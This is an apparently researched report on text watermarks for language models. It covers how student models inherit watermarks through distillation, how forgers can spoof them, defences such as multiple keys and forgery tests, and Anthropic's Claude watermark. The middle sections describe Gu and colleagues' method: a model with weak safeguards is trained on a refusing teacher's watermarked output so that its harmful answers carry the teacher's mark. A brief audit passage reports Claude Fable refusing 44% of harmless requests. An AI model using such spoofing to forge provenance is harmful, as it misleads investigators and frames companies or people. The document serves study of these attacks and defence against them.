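The result for KGW at k = 2 shows that pooling text can reveal a very weak watermark. A p-value of 2 × 10⁻²³ over a million tokens corresponds to a z-score of about 10, which means the student chose green tokens only about half a percentage point more often than chance. That is one extra green token in a text of 200 tokens, too few to notice, but about 5,000 in a million tokens, roughly ten times the standard deviation. The excess grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so a tester who can collect enough text can detect any real preference.

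The amount of student text needed to detect the watermark depends heavily on the context length, k. At k = 2, 100,000 tokens from the KGW student gave a p-value of only 0.002, and at k = 3 even a million tokens showed no sign of the watermark. Pan and colleagues also found that watermarks can collide when a student learns from several watermarked teachers, which makes the student harder to trace. Rewriting the teacher's text before training largely removed the watermark's trace.

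Sander and colleagues found a clear trace at k = 3, the setting where Pan and colleagues' test had failed. Their teacher, a 14-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, solved 5,000 maths problems under each of three watermarks. They kept only complete solutions with correct answers and no long repetitions, about 2,000 to 2,400 per watermark, and trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on them. Each test pooled 1.4 to 2.2 million predictions. The p-values were about 10⁻³⁶ for TextSeal, 10⁻²⁵ for Aaronson's scheme and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for SynthID-Text.

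The ranking partly reflects the set-up. Of the three tests, only TextSeal's gives more weight to positions where the model had several plausible words. Aaronson's scheme also had the least training text, because more of its solutions got stuck in loops and failed the filter. When Sander and colleagues gave every student the same amount of text, Aaronson's scheme left the strongest trace.

The results probably differ from Pan and colleagues' because the test text was different. Sander and colleagues fed each student the solutions it had trained on, so it had already seen the contexts and may have remembered some of the words that followed. Pan and colleagues' student wrote about other subjects, where many contexts were new. The more sensitive test therefore requires the company to have a good idea of which outputs the suspect used, for instance from records of a customer's queries. It also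 requires access to the suspect's predictions at every position, which a competitor with a closed model would have no reason to provide.

Even a tiny p-value shows only that the suspect's training data contained watermarked text or text derived from it. A developer that trains on web pages could pick up some of this text by accident, without querying the company's chatbot. A negative result doesn't rule out copying, because rewriting the text can erase the trace.

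A student model can pick up a watermark without seeing any of the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied students that write their own answers and receive only a score for each from another company's model. The scoring model slightly raises or lowers the score depending on secretly chosen features of the answer, such as the style of quotation marks or which of two ways it solves a programming problem. After training, the students' answers showed the favoured features more often. The test detected all eight marked models, and all 40 unrelated models used as a check stayed below the threshold. Ordinary text detectors would not find this watermark because it is in the model's behaviour rather than in individual tokens.

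### From a trace to a forgery

Spoofing requires a much stronger signal than tracing. A company looking for copies can pool a million tokens, but a forger needs a single text, perhaps a few hundred tokens long, to pass the ordinary test. Text from Pan and colleagues' KGW student at k = 2 would fail that test, although the student's pooled output leaves almost no doubt that it was trained on watermarked text.

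In the TextSeal paper's SynthID-Text experiment, a single typical solution by the watermarked teacher, a few thousand tokens long, had a p-value of about 10⁻¹². Evidence of similar strength from the student required more than a million of its predictions.

Some students learn the watermark well enough for a detector to find it in a single text. In *WoE Wrote It?*, the detector flagged about 80% of the student texts, judging each one separately. It also flagged slightly more than the intended 1% of the control students' texts, so the paper recommends including such students when setting the threshold. The high detection rate may be due to the watermark's single green list, since a fixed list was also the easiest pattern for Gu and colleagues' students to learn. A student like this is easy to trace, but its texts could also be mistaken for the teacher's.

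## Forged watermarks and what a detected watermark proves, 2023 to 2026

Gu et al. (2024) tested whether a student model could learn a watermark from its teacher model's harmless answers and reproduce it in harmful text. A forger could use such text to damage the reputation of the company that owns the teacher model. The forger needs a student model because the teacher would refuse to write the harmful text.

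### The spoofing experiment

The teacher was Llama 2-Chat 7B, a chat model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. Gu and colleagues had it respond to 52,000 everyday instructions with the KGW watermark applied at k = 1 and δ = 2. They then trained Alpaca-7B, a model with weaker safeguards, on watermarked responses from this set. Training took about two hours on four A100 graphics processors and required neither the watermark's key nor its detector.

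Gu et al. asked each model 200 toxic questions from the HarmfulQ benchmark, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers would help someone do harm. The teacher gave no harmful answers. Alpaca-7B gave harmful answers to 80% of the questions before training and 71% afterwards, so it learned little of the teacher's harmlessness.

The forger's model picked up some of the watermark. Its harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002 and a median length of 593 tokens. The median p-value was 0.04 for 200-token slices of the same answers. This signal is much weaker than in the main experiments, where the sampling-based student for the same watermark reached 8 × 10⁻⁷ in 200 tokens. The forger had less training text, and chat models usually have less freedom in choosing words. The harmful answers also covered subjects that the training answers presumably avoided.

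Whether the forgery succeeds depends on the detector's threshold. The median answer passes a test that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated texts, but fails the stricter z = 4 test. A 593-token text with a p-value of 0.002 has about 180 green tokens, compared with 148 expected by chance and 191 needed for z = 4. With the same share of green tokens, a text would need roughly 1,100 tokens to pass.

A careful investigator would not accuse a company based on a test that wrongly flags one innocent text in a hundred. But a forger can produce many texts and needs only one to pass, so the median understates the danger. Gu and colleagues presented the experiment as a proof of concept, and it shows that training a model on harmless text can be enough to make its harmful answers carry a watermark.

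### Detection without blame

Gu and colleagues concluded that people can use watermarks to show that a text is machine-made, but should not use them to blame a particular model, because another model can learn to produce the same watermark. If police find a company's watermark in a threatening letter, they are right to suspect that a machine wrote it, but they would be wrong to blame the company's model if an imitation of it wrote the letter.

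The company's model may have written the letter or polished someone else's draft, or the letter may have come from another model that learned the watermark. A p-value of 10⁻²⁰ would not distinguish between these explanations any better than a p-value of 10⁻⁶.

The paper's ethics statement defends publishing the attack on similar grounds. If people know that a watermark does not prove which model wrote a text, a forged one can do much less harm.

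Many people still want to use watermarks to attribute text, and forgery can mislead them. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues point out in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2025) that a company could dismiss its model's real output as a forgery. Some proposed watermarks encode a customer's identity, so a forger could incriminate a particular person.

### Using two keys

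Gu and colleagues suggested that a company could make its watermark harder to learn by using several keys. To test this, they trained new students on text watermarked with two keys, each used for half the samples. These students were Llama 2 7B models from the main set-up, not the chat forger. The table shows the median p-values for 200-token texts.

| Watermark | One key | Two keys, tested with the first | Two keys, tested with the second |
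|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, k = 1, δ = 2 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Aar, k = 2 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| KTH, s = 1 | 0.0001 | 0.08 | 0.0001 |

With KGW and Aar, the students learned both watermarks weakly. For KGW, the signal for each key fell from about five standard deviations to about two, so a forger would need roughly five times as much text to reach the same p-value. If the chat forger's signal weakened by the same proportion, its median p-value would rise from 0.002 to about 0.1, which is very weak evidence. The defence worked less well for KTH, because the student still learned one of the two keys well enough to reach the lowest p-value the test can give.

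Using multiple keys weakens the test for genuine text. The detector has to try every key, which gives unrelated text more chances to match one by luck. The simplest correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of keys. This makes no practical difference to a long text with a p-value of 10⁻¹⁸, but with 100 keys, a short text would need a p-value of 0.0001 on one key to count as significant at 1%.

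Using two keys might also help expose a forgery, because genuine text carries only one key's watermark, while the student models' text tended to carry traces of both. Gu and colleagues did not test this idea.

### Telling forged text from genuine text

Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich found a way to check whether a text's watermark is forged without changing the watermarking scheme. A real watermarking decoder has the key, so it can favour green tokens as easily after rare word sequences as after common ones. A forger knows which tokens are green only after sequences that appeared often enough in the training data. Forged text should therefore have a higher share of green tokens after common word sequences than after rare ones.

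The company that holds the key can test for this difference in a text that its detector has already flagged:

1. It marks each token as green or red.
2. It looks up how often the token and its context occur together in a large collection of ordinary text, since it does not have the forger's training data.
3. It calculates the correlation between colour and frequency.
4. It has its own model continue from the first 25 tokens of the suspect text, with the watermark on, and calculates the same correlation for the new text.
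5. It compares the two correlations.

The new text is necessary because colour and frequency are slightly correlated even in genuine text. In common sequences, there are often few likely next tokens, so the green bonus has little effect and the token's colour is mostly chance. Genuine text is therefore a little less green in common sequences, whereas the test treats extra green there as a sign of forgery.

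If $S$ is the correlation in the suspect text, $S'$ the correlation in the new text, and $T$ and $T'$ their lengths in tokens, the test statistic is

$$Z = \frac{S - S'}{\sqrt{1/T + 1/T'}}$$

For genuine text, $Z$ should follow a standard normal distribution. The test needs a lot of text because, at a false positive rate of 1%, the two correlations have to differ by roughly 0.16 when both texts have 500 tokens, but only by about 0.07 when they have 3,000.

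Gloaguen and colleagues tried the test on two kinds of forger. The first was a Pythia 1.4B student trained with Gu et al.'s method on 640,000 texts from a watermarked Llama 2 7B. The second estimated the green lists by comparing word frequencies in watermarked and human text. The table shows the share of forgeries the test detected at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Forger | Context length | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
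|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled student | k = 1 | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Distilled student | k = 2 | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Frequency-based | k = 1 | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Frequency-based | k = 2 | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
| Frequency-based | k = 3 | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |

The test wrongly flagged genuine text at about the intended rate, even after people had mixed in up to 20% of their own writing or another model had paraphrased it. Training the distilled student on nine times as much data made its texts only slightly harder to detect. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of its 1,000-token texts that the test flagged fell from 94% to 87%.

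These figures describe pooled text more than single documents. Gloaguen and colleagues joined texts of 50 to 400 tokens to reach each length and kept only the joined texts that passed z = 4. The results for 3,000 tokens apply to a company that has many suspicious texts from one source. If the company could test only single letters of 500 tokens, it would miss about half the distilled forgeries. It would miss more on a second set of prompts, where the test caught only 42% at k = 1 and 36% at k = 2.

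The results also vary with the watermark. For Aar, the test detected about 90% of the forgeries at 500 tokens, although its false positive rate was closer to 2% than 1%. For KTH, it detected 65% with four possible starting points in the key and 30% with 256. Gloaguen and colleagues left out KGW at k = 0 because other researchers had shown that a forger can copy its single green list perfectly, which leaves no gaps for the test to detect.

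Gloaguen and colleagues do not guarantee that the test will catch future forgers, and they suspect that a forger that adapts as it learns could avoid leaving the same traces. The test would also be of little use against someone who has the key, or who reverses the meaning of a genuine answer by changing a few words. It is designed to tolerate human edits, so it should usually classify the altered answer as genuine.

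Another difficulty is that only the company can run the test, which requires both the key and the watermarked model. The accused company would itself be declaring the text a forgery, and outsiders could not check the result without its cooperation. The test makes attribution more reliable for a company's own investigations, but it doesn't give a court or a newspaper independent evidence.

A company can also choose a watermark that is harder to forge. In the ETH Zurich experiments, distilled students could not reliably forge KGW at k = 3. But a longer context (higher k) makes the watermark easier to lose through editing. Changing a random 10% of the tokens leaves about 81% of the token scores intact at k = 1, but only about 59% at k = 4. Watermarks built on cryptography have so far resisted spoofing, but they are similarly less robust.

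Results from 2023 and 2024 may understate what forgers can do. In *RLSpoofer*, Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026) forged one watermark in 62% of attempts with 100 training examples, compared with 6% for the Gu method with 10,000. The two methods did about equally well on the KGW watermark (58% and 57%).

### What providers say about a detected watermark

This argument now applies to text that people read every day. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required AI providers serving its market to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. To comply, the company adopted a version of SynthID-Text, the watermark in Google's Gemini, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic applies it worldwide and has been extending it to older Claude models. Google and OpenAI use SynthID for images, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude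 secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026).

The duty to mark AI-generated text is separate from the duty to tell readers that AI generated it. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the EU's disclosure rule generally covers only published text that informs the public about certain matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if someone with legal responsibility for the publication has genuinely reviewed the text. A newspaper that has reviewed watermarked text in this way can therefore lawfully print it without a label.

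SynthID-Text's knockout tournament creates the same kind of pattern that student models learn from KGW. In the simplest version, the decoder draws two candidate tokens, each with a value of 0 or 1, and keeps the one with the higher value, choosing at random if they tie. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% probability, and "overcast" has the value 1 and "grey" the value 0. The decoder chooses "grey" only if it draws "grey" twice, so "overcast" appears 75% of the time.

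After other words, the values may be reversed or equal. Averaged over all four combinations of values, each word still appears half the time, so the watermark need not reduce quality. But the chosen words have an average value of 0.625 instead of 0.5, and the detector tests for this excess. The full scheme runs several rounds, each with its own set of values. With a fixed key, the preference in any one context stays the same, so a student model trained on that context often enough can learn it.

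Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive" because Claude may have proofread, translated or summarised a text that someone else wrote, or someone may have changed the text after Claude processed it. In both cases, Claude handled the text. The page doesn't mention that another model might have learned to imitate the watermark.

The August explainer comes closer to addressing this possibility. According to the explainer, the detector can't tell whether a different AI wrote a text, because even if that AI had a watermark, "it would have a different key". That is a reasonable assumption about a competitor that adds its own watermark, but the weights of a student trained on Claude's text could reproduce some of the preferences that Claude's key creates, without the student needing a key. Anthropic's detector could then find Claude's watermark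 in text that Claude had never processed. The student's developer might not intend this if the training data came from the web.

The omission matters because Anthropic offers the detector in a private preview to groups that include law enforcement and the media, which are likely to ask which company's model was involved. Anthropic says the watermark contains no information about users, so at least it can't incriminate a particular customer.

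### Could a student forge Claude's watermark?

Whether Anthropic's watermark could be forged by distillation depends largely on its context length, which Anthropic has not disclosed. In its explainer, Anthropic says only that the watermark uses the key and "a few words that come before". If that means three tokens or more, the published experiments suggest that forging a single text this way would be hard. Pan and colleagues found no trace of SynthID-Text in their student models at context lengths of k = 2 or k = 3, and the trace that Sander and colleagues found at k = 3 was far too weak to forge a single text.

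These students, like those of Gu and colleagues, learned from models that the researchers had watermarked themselves, rather than from Gemini or Claude. They also trained on far less text than a large developer could collect. More training strengthened the learned watermark in every case where Gu and colleagues varied the amount of training, so the failures at k = 2 and k = 3 don't establish a limit on what students can learn. Forgery would be much easier if a watermark used a shorter context, and outsiders can't rule out that one does.

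In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to learn about Claude's watermark without the key or access to the detector. Desyatirikov asked Claude models to write out a 40-digit number and then choose one of four fruits. A watermark should make the choice depend on the digits just before it. In September, the share of answers naming the favourite fruit varied across numbers by 57 percentage points for Claude Fable 5.1, which had the watermark. It varied by 7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12 for Claude Sonnet 5, which did not have it yet.

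By November, Anthropic had listed both Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as watermarked. Sonnet 5 now varied by 47 points, in much the same pattern as Fable, but Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear effect. Desyatirikov considers a watermark with shared keys the most plausible explanation. If that is right, a student model could learn the same preferences from several Claude models, and Anthropic would lack the protection that separate keys for each model might offer.

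The evidence is weaker than it appears from the numbers. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some numbers more often than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. An open model with no watermark also varied by 59 points on the same kind of task. The audit found only an upper limit of 14 tokens for the context length, and that limit holds only if the watermark caused the effect and Claude divides numbers into tokens as inferred.
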